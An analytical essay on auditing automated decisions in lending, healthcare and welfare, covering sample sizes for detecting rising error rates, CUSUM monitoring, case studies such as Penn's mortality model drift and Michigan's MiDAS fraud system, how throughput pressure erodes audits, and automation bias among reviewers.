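Suppose a lender has 200 branches of equal size, and a broken data feed makes every decision at one of them wrong. The overall error rate is 1 in 200. An auditor who draws 250 files at random from all the branches has a 71% chance of finding an error. An auditor who saves time by visiting five branches and checking 50 files at each has only a 2.5% chance, because the bad branch has to be one of the five. The 50 files from each branch are either all correct or all wrong, so checking 250 files is no more likely to find an error than checking one file at each of the five branches.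 The same problem affects an auditor who checks only the first Monday of each month.

Reviewers' mistakes can be clustered too. A sensitivity of 50% might mean that reviewers miss half of all errors at random, or that they always recognise one kind of error and never another. At a 10% audit rate, the formula gives an average of 20 wrong decisions before the first catch. If there are two equally common kinds of fault and reviewers can recognise only one, they will catch that kind after an average of 10 wrong decisions of that kind, but they will never catch the other, however many cases they check.

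One advantage of clustering is that once an auditor traces an error to its cause, staff can search for every other case the same fault affected.

### Noticing that errors have become more common

Most systems make some mistakes even when they work as intended. If an error rate of 2% is normal, an auditor learns nothing new from finding one error. To notice that the rate has risen to 4%, the auditor needs to check enough cases to distinguish a real increase from chance.

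Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If *p*₀ is the normal error rate and *p*₁ is the higher one, the number of checks needed is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the auditor needs a sample (*n*) of about 391 cases. The auditor would expect about 8 errors in that sample at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise an alarm at 13 or more.

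For a system that makes 1,000 decisions a month, of which 4% are now wrong:

| Audit rate | Checks a month | Average wrong decisions up to the first catch | Months to complete 391 checks | Wrong decisions in those months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 3.9 | 156 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 7.8 | 313 |
| 2% | 20 | 50 | 19.5 | 782 |

At a 2% audit rate, reviewers will probably see an error within the first two or three months, but they will need more than a year and a half to show that the error rate has doubled. A doubling takes even longer to detect when errors are rarer. Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% takes about 4,000 checks, which means 40 months at a 10% audit rate and almost 17 years at 2%.

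The figure of 391 checks is also optimistic, because it assumes perfect reviewers and an exactly known normal rate. If reviewers recognise 70% of errors, the auditor needs about 563 checks. If the auditor has to estimate the normal rate from an earlier sample of the same size, the auditor needs about 900 checks in each period, even with perfect reviewers.

### Small groups

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% in each of ten equally large groups. It needs 391 checks per group, or 3,910 in total.

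Testing ten groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among ten independent tests is 40%. The hospital can reduce this to about 5% by allowing each test only a 0.5% chance, but each group then needs about 691 checks. At 1,000 decisions a month, the total of 6,910 checks would take almost six years at a 10% audit rate and 29 years at 2%.

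Feng and colleagues point out that the hospital also has to estimate each group's normal performance before it starts, and to correct for testing the groups repeatedly. A hospital without the resources for this could focus on the two or three groups that a fault would harm most. It could then detect only very large faults in the others.

### Looking every month

Few auditors would wait 19 months before looking at their results. If they instead run a new test on each month's cases, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating a test on all the data so far also raises the chance of a false alarm, as it did in Li's experiments with language models as judges.

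A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated looks. After each checked case, the auditor updates a running total:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − 0.03)

Here *xₜ* is 1 if case *t* is wrong and 0 if it is right. An error adds 0.97 to the total and a correct decision subtracts 0.03, but the total never falls below zero. The 0.03 is halfway between the normal error rate of 2% and the 4% rate that the auditor wants to detect. At 2% the total tends to drift down towards zero, and at 4% it tends to climb. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit. If the limit is 3, for example, four errors within 30 cases will trigger the alarm.

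The choice of limit is a trade-off between speed and false alarms:

| Limit | Average checks before a false alarm (error rate 2%) | Average checks before a true alarm (error rate 4%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1,200 | 190 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 280 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 375 |

With the chart's limit set at 4 and 100 checks a month, the auditor would get a false alarm about every two and a half years and would notice a doubling of errors after about three months on average. With 20 checks a month, noticing the doubling would take 14 months. The chart makes better use of each check, but not enough to make up for doing 80% fewer checks.

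Feng and colleagues instead set their limits based on the chance of at least one false alarm over a whole monitoring period. Their alarms go to a quality team, which looks for the cause and decides what to change, so each false alarm takes up staff time.

Some sequential tests give a firmer guarantee. One version tracks a ratio that compares how likely the results are at an error rate of 4% and at 2%. The ratio starts at 1. Each error doubles it, because an error is twice as likely at 4%. Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.96 ÷ 0.98, which shrinks it by about 2%. If the true rate stays at 2%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks it. Li's betting test relies on the same principle.

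The ratio is slow to detect a fault that starts late. After 1,000 checks at the normal error rate, it will typically have shrunk to about 0.002. If errors then double, the auditor will need roughly 800 checks just to bring it back to 1. The CUSUM avoids this because its total can't fall below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm if no fault occurs. For a system that will run for years, the CUSUM seems the better choice.

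### The case for formal testing

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring methods with known error rates should be standard for medical software. They describe current monitoring as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive", with clinicians occasionally looking at average performance. By the time a clinician notices a decline, patients may already have been harmed. A formal test requires the hospital to decide beforehand how large a decline matters and how many false alarms it will accept.

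One proposal is to test both whether performance has dropped by more than an acceptable margin and whether it is now below a fixed minimum. The second test matters because software that was barely good enough at the start could fall below the minimum after a small decline.

The acceptable margin strongly affects how many checks are needed. If the normal error rate is 2% and the hospital will tolerate an increase of one percentage point, it needs about 1,985 checks to show that a true rate of 4% exceeds the 3% limit. This is five times as many as it would need with no margin, when the limit is 2%.

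Another test checks for changes in where errors occur. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 1% for younger patients and rises from 2% to 3% for an equally large group of older patients. The average is still 2%, so a test of overall performance would miss the change. Dolin and colleagues would instead compare the joint pattern of patient characteristics and errors before and after deployment. This can reveal a fault in a group that nobody thought to test separately, although identifying the group takes further work.

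One alternative is software that keeps retraining itself. It can adapt quickly, but it needs a steady supply of true outcomes, and regulators would have to assess a constantly changing product. Bayesian change-point methods estimate the probability that a change has occurred, but they rely on assumptions about how likely changes are, and hospitals rarely have good grounds for these. Conformal methods check whether new cases still look interchangeable with old ones, but they can fail when cases are related, as those from the same hospital often are.

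That last objection also applies to the proposal, whose tests allow conditions to change between periods but assume that cases within each period are independent. Dolin and colleagues leave this problem for future work, along with the shortage of true outcomes and the difficulty of detecting gradual decline.

The shortage of outcomes seems the most serious of these problems. With 20 checks a month, a quarterly test would have 60 cases. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, a test with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm would detect the change only about 22% of the time. A hospital could pass that test every quarter for a year even though its software's error rate had doubled. Formal testing would still improve on occasional checks, but only if the hospital reports how large an increase in errors each test could have detected.

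### The University of Pennsylvania's mortality model

Since January 2019, the University of Pennsylvania's health system has used software that estimates a cancer outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. A risk of at least 10% prompts the doctor to consider talking to the patient about end-of-life care. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, studied 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the software flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it flagged 42.3%.

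The likely cause was fewer blood tests. The software relies partly on laboratory results from the previous six months, and the share of appointments with no recent results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the software gave patients without recent results an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the others. Overall mortality was similar in both periods, though the researchers couldn't rule out unrecorded differences in how ill the patients were.

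This fault was so large that, by the formula used earlier, a hospital that knew the normal sensitivity would need only about 56 deaths to detect it. The hospital could also check every patient with little effort, because deaths appear in existing records. The main delay was the wait for outcomes. The hospital couldn't know the full results for patients seen at the start of June until the end of November, and Parikh and colleagues report that the software's scores began returning to normal towards the end of 2020. An audit based on deaths would have detected the fault when it was already fading.

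The number of alerts changed much sooner. After adjustment for earlier trends, the share of appointments that the software flagged fell from 35.0% to 28.2%. Someone counting alerts could have noticed the drop within weeks, but couldn't have told from the count alone whether the software was missing patients or the patients were healthier.

The choice of measure mattered as much as the delay. The later journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that neither calibration nor overall discrimination declined markedly. A monthly chart of either might have stayed within its limits while doctors lost more than a quarter of the useful prompts.

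Accounts of the fault differ for a similar reason. Navathe and Parikh, in *How the Pandemic Made Algorithms Go Haywire*, say the software became 30% less likely to identify a sick patient, which is close to the relative fall from 58.8% to 42.3%. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* reports that the software became seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths. That figure looks more like the fall in the share of appointments flagged, which isn't a measure of accuracy.

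A routine check found the problem, according to KFF Health News. Parikh told the outlet that the software had failed hundreds of times to prompt conversations that patients needed, and that many institutions don't routinely monitor such products.

Slow decline can be harder to notice. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* compared results from before and during the pandemic for a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers said the score's positive predictive value had fallen by 4% over five years, which meant about 18,000 more false positives by 2021. The decline averaged less than 1% a year, so comparing every year with the same starting point would have made it easier to see than comparing each year with the one before.

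### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Errors in Michigan's automated unemployment system were so common that almost any random check could have found them. The state introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to collect unemployment taxes and pay benefits, according to OPEN MINDS's *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS also identified suspected fraud and assessed penalties, in many cases without staff involvement. The state stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

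The first figures for its error rate came much later. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings in a partial state review were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count as 20,965 out of 22,427. The full results came in August 2017, almost four years after the system began, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

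| How the agency originally decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These cases exclude people who had appealed. The 93% from the partial review was higher than the final 85%, which shows why a partial review needs a random sample for its result to apply to all cases.

At an error rate of 85%, a reviewer who checked three random cases would have had a 99.7% chance of finding at least one error. The computer alone made about 1,800 of these fraud findings a month, of which about 1,550 were wrong. Even if reviewers had audited only 1% of the findings, they would have caught the first error after an average of 100 wrong findings, or about two days, assuming they recognized every error they checked.

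Reviewers might not have recognised the errors, however. In many cases the agency had spread a person's wages for a three-month quarter evenly over every week. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight, averaging would make it look as though this person had earned $500 in each of those eight weeks and had hidden it.

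This practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed, accounted for 72% of the 6,872 reversals that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had made by May 2017 in cases with some staff involvement, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A reviewer who followed the agency's own rule would have approved all of those fraud findings, at any audit rate. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to ask the employer for weekly wages, and the agency says that employers often didn't comply with such requests.

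The number of errors an audit finds also depends on how it defines an error. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. An auditor who checked only for overpayment would have counted those decisions as correct, even though the state had wrongly penalised people for fraud.

Warning signs appeared before the review. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, and that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the fraud findings. The backlog had started growing before MiDAS began, and people who appeal aren't a random sample. Still, these signs would have justified checking a few dozen randomly chosen fraud files by asking employers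 what those people had earned each week.

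## Why audits shrink under throughput pressure

An organisation that audits 10% of its decisions can end up auditing 2% without anyone choosing the lower figure. Audits need experienced staff, who also have ordinary cases to handle. Managers can see how many cases their staff finish each day, but not the errors that audits prevent. Software can also add decisions faster than an organisation adds reviewers. All this creates pressure to process more cases per hour or per member of staff, known as throughput pressure, and audits are easy to drop.

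Support for this argument comes mostly from economic theory and from research on factories, a bank and industrial accidents. That research wasn't about audits of automated decisions, so applying it to those audits takes some judgment.

### Checks get whatever time is left

Suppose an insurance examiner works 480 minutes a day. A new claim takes her 10 minutes, and a careful check of a claim that software has already decided takes 20. She handles 38 claims and makes 5 checks a day. Her manager then raises her target to 45 claims. Those take 450 minutes, so she has time for only one check. An 18% increase in claims has cut her checks by 80%.

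*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes the same pattern in companies including makers of cars, chemicals and semiconductors. When output fell short of a target, staff first gave up breaks and worked overtime. Once they could not work any more hours, they cut back on maintenance, training and process improvement.

When staff skip maintenance to spend more hours on production, output rises at first, because a machine that misses its service usually keeps running. The damage builds up slowly, and in Repenning and Sterman's simulation it eventually reduces output by more than the extra hours add. Managers then see output fall and push harder, so staff skip more maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

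The chemical company Du Pont discovered in 1991 that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, while its equipment was running less of the time. Its mechanics were busy with breakdowns that planned maintenance could have prevented. Plants that joined a programme to restore planned maintenance cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants outside the programme rose by 7%. Better managers may have been quicker to join, so the programme may not have caused the whole difference.

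Skipped audits can create extra work that leaves staff less time to audit new cases. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually had to review 62,784 old fraud findings, far more than it would have needed to check in the first month to discover the problem.

It is harder to notice when audits have been cut too far than when maintenance has. A broken pump stops production, so the manager finds out that something is wrong. A wrongly refused loan doesn't stop anything, and the lender never sees the repayments it would have received.

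### Rewards for work that managers can count

Staff have less reason to set aside time for checking if their pay or promotion depends on how many cases they finish. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account. When an employer wants a worker to do two jobs but can measure only one, rewarding that one draws effort away from the other.

Suppose a loan officer finds an hour of checking exactly as tiring as an hour of processing applications. If the bank pays a bonus for each application processed and nothing for checks, the officer does better by spending every spare hour on processing, even if the bonus is small. A larger bonus makes the bank's problem worse. The model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and staff respond strongly to incentives.

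The bank could instead pay for each completed check, but that rewards the number of checks, not the care taken. It could also give the two jobs to different people, so that nobody has to choose between checking a file and meeting a processing target. This seems better for an organisation large enough to afford it, although managers can still move the auditors to casework when a backlog builds up.

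The theory assumes that workers respond to rewards, but many nurses and loan officers would check cases without any reward because they want to get them right. Still, even a conscientious examiner with 45 claims to finish has only 30 minutes left for checking.

Even a manager who values audits will struggle to show what they achieved. Suppose an audit finds a broken data feed after 10 wrong refusals. To estimate how many more the audit prevented, the lender would have to guess how long the fault would otherwise have lasted. But the auditors' salaries appear in the budget every month. The title of Repenning and Sterman's article, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened", comes from an engineer at a car company describing this imbalance. They found that companies tended to promote people who rescued troubled projects, and that these people then favoured others like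 themselves. People whose careful work kept a project out of trouble had no comparable achievement to show.

### More software than reviewers

The audit rate falls when the number of decisions grows but the number of checks stays the same. Suppose a lender's staff check 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions a month, and decisions then grow by 5% a month. After 14 months the audit rate has halved to 5%, and after two years it is about 3%. The staff still complete 1,000 checks every month, so a manager who tracks only that number won't notice the decline.

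In hospitals, the number of systems is growing as well as the number of decisions. Inova Health, in Virginia, uses about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more each month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. At that pace, it would have more than 200 within a year. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 AI uses in operation and developed about a third of them itself. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, said the amount of AI was "starting to outpace our ability to deal with it by hand". Inova had been tracking its tools in spreadsheets, and vendors' performance reports were hard to compare because each covered a single feature.

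KFF Health News reports that Stanford staff spent 115 hours auditing two models for fairness and reliability, or about 58 hours each. If Inova spent that long on each of 12 new features a month, it would need about 690 hours a month, or more than four full-time staff, before rechecking any older features. This is a rough upper estimate because many features are simpler than Stanford's models or carry little risk.

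Stanford's audit also took eight to ten months, although one person working full-time could do the 115 hours of work in under three weeks. Most of that period must have gone on something other than the audit work, perhaps waiting for data or for people with other jobs to do. Hiring another analyst may not help much if the delay comes from waiting for a busy doctor to review cases.

Both Inova and Mount Sinai use a monitoring platform from Signal 1 to reduce this work. Inova helped develop it, so its staff aren't neutral judges. McManus said standard sets of measures now cover about 95% of what Inova needs to monitor a typical application, which saves staff from designing each set from scratch. Adding tools to the monitoring module took roughly six to eight weeks. Mount Sinai is more cautious and is testing the platform on four technologies to see whether it can match the hospital's existing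 checks with less staff time.

An automated monitoring platform can calculate a sepsis alert's sensitivity every night if the outcomes are already recorded. People still have to decide whether those outcomes are reliable, read the disputed cases and investigate alarms. Automation therefore seems likely to help most with the checks that already took the least work.

The audit rate doesn't have to fall when software takes over decisions, because an organisation could use some of the staff time it saves for audits. Suppose software takes over 10,000 decisions a month that used to take staff 10 minutes each, which saves about 1,670 hours. Auditing 10% of them at 20 minutes each would take about 330 hours, a fifth of the time saved.

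Auditing falls if managers use all the saved hours for something else, such as cutting jobs or taking on more cases. In the successful programmes that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often reserved the time freed by improvements for further improvement. They found few such programmes, and companies more often responded to early gains by cutting staff or setting higher targets. If a hospital or lender justifies buying the software by counting every saved hour as a lower wage bill, it has in effect left no time for audits.

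### A bank's lending centre

Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, studied a consumer-lending centre at a large British bank, where staff could respond to excess requests by working longer hours or spending less time on each request. They used the bank's records, interviews and observation to fit a simulation model of these responses. They found that a temporary shortage of staff could permanently lower the standard of service.

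Suppose a lending team normally spends 20 minutes on each of 100 applications a day, or about 33 hours of work. During a busy month, they cut this to 15 minutes by skipping a second look at income documents. No complaints follow, because borrowers won't default for months or years. When the bank plans next year's staffing, it uses the recent average of 15 minutes and budgets for 25 hours of work a day. The team then lacks the staff to go back to 20 minutes, even though the busy month is over.

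The bank may even record this as a rise in productivity, since each person now handles a third more applications. The rise is real if the second look never caught any errors, but the bank can't tell without knowing how many it used to catch, or how the loans later performed.

Oliva and Sterman's study of customer service at one lending centre shows how a standard can ratchet downwards. The same can happen to audits, though the study doesn't measure how fast an audit programme shrinks. Audits are easier to cut than customer service because a customer may complain about a rushed conversation, while a loan applicant doesn't know whether anyone audited the decision.

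### Drift towards the limit

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argues in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) that major accidents often follow a long series of ordinary decisions, each of which saved money or effort. Managers push to lower costs, while staff constantly try small variations in how they work and tend to keep those that save effort. The organisation gradually loses its safeguards and drifts towards the limit of safe operation, and nobody may know where that limit is until someone crosses it.

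One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. He traces the accident to decisions about such things as passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and docking, made in separate parts of the business. Each decision-maker was trying to run one part of the operation efficiently, and none could see how the choices combined.

In his account, drift is especially likely where a system has several layers of protection. If one layer fails, the others usually prevent an accident, so nobody notices the failure. A hospital might rely on the vendor's tests, the nurse who receives an alert, and a monthly audit. If the audit lapses for three months, patients will probably suffer no visible harm. Meanwhile, the nurse may trust the alert more because she believes someone is auditing it.

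Rasmussen worked largely from accident investigations, which leave out organisations that trimmed their safeguards and came to no harm. His evidence can therefore show how drift leads to disaster, but not how often. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift he described. This shows that his account is coherent, but the simulation was built on his assumptions, so it can't confirm that real organisations behave this way.

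His most useful remark for auditors is that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." In a hospital or bank, the audit is part of that channel. If throughput pressure weakens the audit, it also weakens the organisation's ability to notice that errors are rising.

### More errors, fewer of them recorded

Suppose a lender's monthly decisions double from 10,000 to 20,000, but its reviewers still have time for only 1,000 checks. They also have to hurry, so they catch 60% of the errors in the decisions they check, down from 80%.

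| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions (2%) | 200 | 400 |
| Audit rate | 10% | 5% |
| Decisions checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions among those checked | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewer sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Errors recorded | 16 | 12 |
| Errors not recorded | 184 | 388 |

Wrong decisions have doubled, but recorded errors have fallen from 16 to 12. Because the audit rate is lower, the lender still checks 1,000 random decisions, which contain about 20 errors whether it makes 10,000 decisions or 20,000. The count fell only because the reviewers are less careful and catch fewer of those errors.

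A manager who doesn't know this sees 1,000 checks in each month and fewer errors in the second, and could reasonably conclude that the software has improved. The manager may then move half the reviewers to the backlog of new applications. With 500 checks and the same sensitivity, the remaining reviewers will record about 6 errors, and this lower count will seem to justify cutting the audit again.

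The same process can hide a real decline in the software's accuracy. If reviewers caught 60% of errors, the error rate could rise from 2% to almost 2.7% before they recorded 16 errors again. The lender would then be making about 530 wrong decisions a month instead of 200, but the number on the manager's report would not change.

Real figures would also vary by chance. If recorded errors average 16 a month, a particular month could easily have 12, so one such fall is weak evidence of a real change. A manager who is short of staff may still welcome it as good news.

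Repenning and Sterman describe a similar mistake about staff, which they call the self-confirming attribution error. Suppose managers think employees are slacking and demand the equivalent of six more hours of productive work a week. The employees find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and take the other four from training and improvement. Output rises by the full six hours' worth. Managers who can't see where the time came from conclude that their pressure worked and that the employees had been slacking. They overestimate the effect of harder work by a factor of three.

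Employees often help to hide the problem. At one company, engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's fault would be discovered first. A reviewer who has rushed through 50 files in an afternoon has a similar reason not to mention how long each one took.

The lender could avoid the mistake by reporting an estimate of all its wrong decisions:

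estimated wrong decisions = recorded errors ÷ (audit rate × reviewer sensitivity)

This gives 16 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80), or 200 errors, in the first month and 12 ÷ (0.05 × 0.60), or 400, in the second. If the lender doesn't know that sensitivity has fallen and still assumes 80%, its second estimate is 300, and the error rate appears to have improved from 2% to 1.5%. An organisation that measured its reviewers' sensitivity only once, when they had plenty of time, can therefore use the correct formula and still underestimate its errors.

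Restoring the audit will make the figures look worse at first. If the lender goes back to checking 10% of its 20,000 decisions, and reviewers again recognise 80% of errors, recorded errors will rise from 12 to 32 even though the software hasn't changed. Similarly, when an oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, restored planned maintenance, its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Repenning and Sterman report that managers persisted because a training game had prepared them for this increase. The refinery's pumps eventually ran for an average of 58 months between failures, up from 12. Managers who restore an audit need the same warning, or they may take the rise in recorded errors as a sign that the software or the staff are getting worse.

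### How much monitoring takes place

Evidence from healthcare suggests that monitoring after deployment is often limited. Dolin and colleagues cite an earlier review's finding that 9% of tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had surveillance plans. That figure doesn't measure how many hospitals monitor the tools they use, since a hospital may monitor a tool whose developer has no plan, and a developer may have a plan that nobody carries out.

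By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled medical devices, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026). The systematic review of 22 studies found that hospitals and regulators made too little use of continuous surveillance, and that hospitals differed in their capacity to oversee AI. The studies varied widely in design, and the reviewers registered their protocol only after extracting the data, so the review is better evidence that the concern is common than of how common the problem is.

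When he was FDA commissioner, Robert Califf said he didn't believe that a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, KFF Health News reports. That seems too sweeping, because Mount Sinai has a dedicated team that tests higher-risk tools before deployment and monitors them afterwards. However, TechTarget's account of the team comes from the hospital's own staff and doesn't include audit results. Mount Sinai is also a large academic hospital, so its example shows little about what a small rural hospital can afford.

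Cost is a constraint even at well-funded hospitals. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked hypothetically whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. Some experts who spoke to KFF Health News suggested using AI to monitor other AI, with a person overseeing both, but they accepted that this would cost more and require scarce specialists.

None of this proves that throughput pressure reduced anyone's audits. A hospital that doesn't monitor a tool may never have done so, may lack the outcome data, or may assume that the vendor is checking. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told KFF Health News that there was no standard for evaluating or monitoring an algorithm. In the interviews with radiology departments mentioned earlier, most of those who did no monitoring said their projects were at an early stage. Conteh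 and colleagues argue that incentives for rapid adoption often conflict with careful monitoring, which fits the throughput explanation, but their review didn't test it.

A better test would follow the same organisations for several years and record their monthly numbers of decisions, checks, reviewers and backlogged cases. If throughput pressure is the cause, checks per decision should fall after a surge in cases, and fall more where reviewers also handle those cases than where audit staff are separate. If the cause is instead a lack of standards or outcomes to check decisions against, checks should be few even where staff have time to spare. Many organisations probably have most of these records already.

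### When fewer checks make sense

A lender that has checked thousands of decisions and found almost no errors has a good reason to check fewer. Reviewers could spend the time on other work, and a needless check of one file may delay a decision for someone else. Repenning and Sterman give a parallel from maintenance, where a plant that fits a more durable pump seal can safely service the pump less often because the equipment is more reliable.

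Cost can also favour shrinking an audit. Suppose each check costs $20, each error caught saves $1,000, 2% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. A monthly audit of 1,000 decisions costs $20,000 and catches 16 errors, which saves $16,000. Counting only the savings from correcting those errors, the audit loses $4,000 a month.

An audit also protects against new faults. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a fault will begin and add 500 wrong decisions a month, at a monthly cost of $500,000. If the audit would end such a fault one month sooner than complaints would, it saves an average of $5,000 for every month it runs, which is enough to cover the loss. A year without such a fault doesn't show that this protection is unnecessary, because at a 1% monthly risk, 89% of years would pass without one.

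Even so, the lender may not need all 1,000 checks for this purpose. A fault that raises the error rate from 2% to 7% would raise the average number of errors recorded per 100 checks from 1.6 to 5.6, and reviewers would probably notice it within two months. A much smaller audit could therefore be efficient if the lender worries mainly about large faults, but it would be a poor choice if a smaller increase could do serious harm, because detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% takes hundreds of checks.

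To justify fewer checks, the lender's good record must also come from random checks by reviewers who could recognise the errors that matter. A fall from 16 recorded errors in one month to 12 in a later one isn't a good record if the reviewers were hurried. The record must cover the current system and kind of case too. Thousands of clean checks on loans to salaried workers are little evidence about a new product for the self-employed, and a software update can make an old record irrelevant.

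The remaining audit has to be large enough to show if the error rate rises again. Rasmussen's ideas support leaner safeguards if this condition is met. He thought it could be safer to operate close to a known limit than to insist on a wide margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. Before an audit is cut, someone should work out how large a fault the smaller sample could miss, and for how long.

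A manager may cut checks because the software has proved reliable or because there is a backlog. Either cut saves the same amount of money, and the manager can defend either with the same low count of recorded errors. If the organisation would not have reduced its checks without a growing caseload, the good record is probably an excuse.

A company can cut a programme too far because it is succeeding. At Du Pont, a member of the team behind the maintenance programme predicted that once problems declined, the company would take people away and the problems would return. Company-wide cost cuts did bring significant job losses, which limited Du Pont's ability to expand the programme.

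## When reviewers approve instead of checking

An audit can become much less effective even when the number of checks stays the same. Suppose a lender's reviewers check 10% of its decisions and recognise 80% of the errors they see. They catch 8 of every 100 wrong decisions. If they start approving files after a glance and recognise only 20% of the errors, they catch 2. The lender would also catch 2 if it kept the careful reviewers and cut the audit rate to 2.5%, but then the fall in the number of checks would be visible in its reports.

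The rate at which reviewers agree with the software doesn't reveal the problem either. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, while a reviewer who approves everything agrees 100% of the time and makes the software look more accurate.

Reviewers may miss an error because they have seen the software's answer, because errors are so rare that they no longer expect one, or because they lack the time or information to find it. These causes often occur together, but a remedy for one may have no effect on the others.

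### Seeing the software's answer first

People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

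| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, so the table probably overstates the harm from wrong ones. The AI was also simulated, and radiologists might stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Still, even the very experienced group misread most of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

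Another mammography experiment suggests that readers look less carefully when the software finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. Eye tracking showed they also spent less time looking at those images.

Experience may protect reviewers from AI errors more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to such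 errors.

### Doctors using language models

Language models can give reasons and cite sources, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when the model cited no source that supported it, but only 35% of the time when they judged that a cited source did support it.

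The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to accept its source, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. The rise in average accuracy is good for patients, but an auditor needs reviewers who can reject the software's answer when it is wrong.

Explanations may not solve this problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

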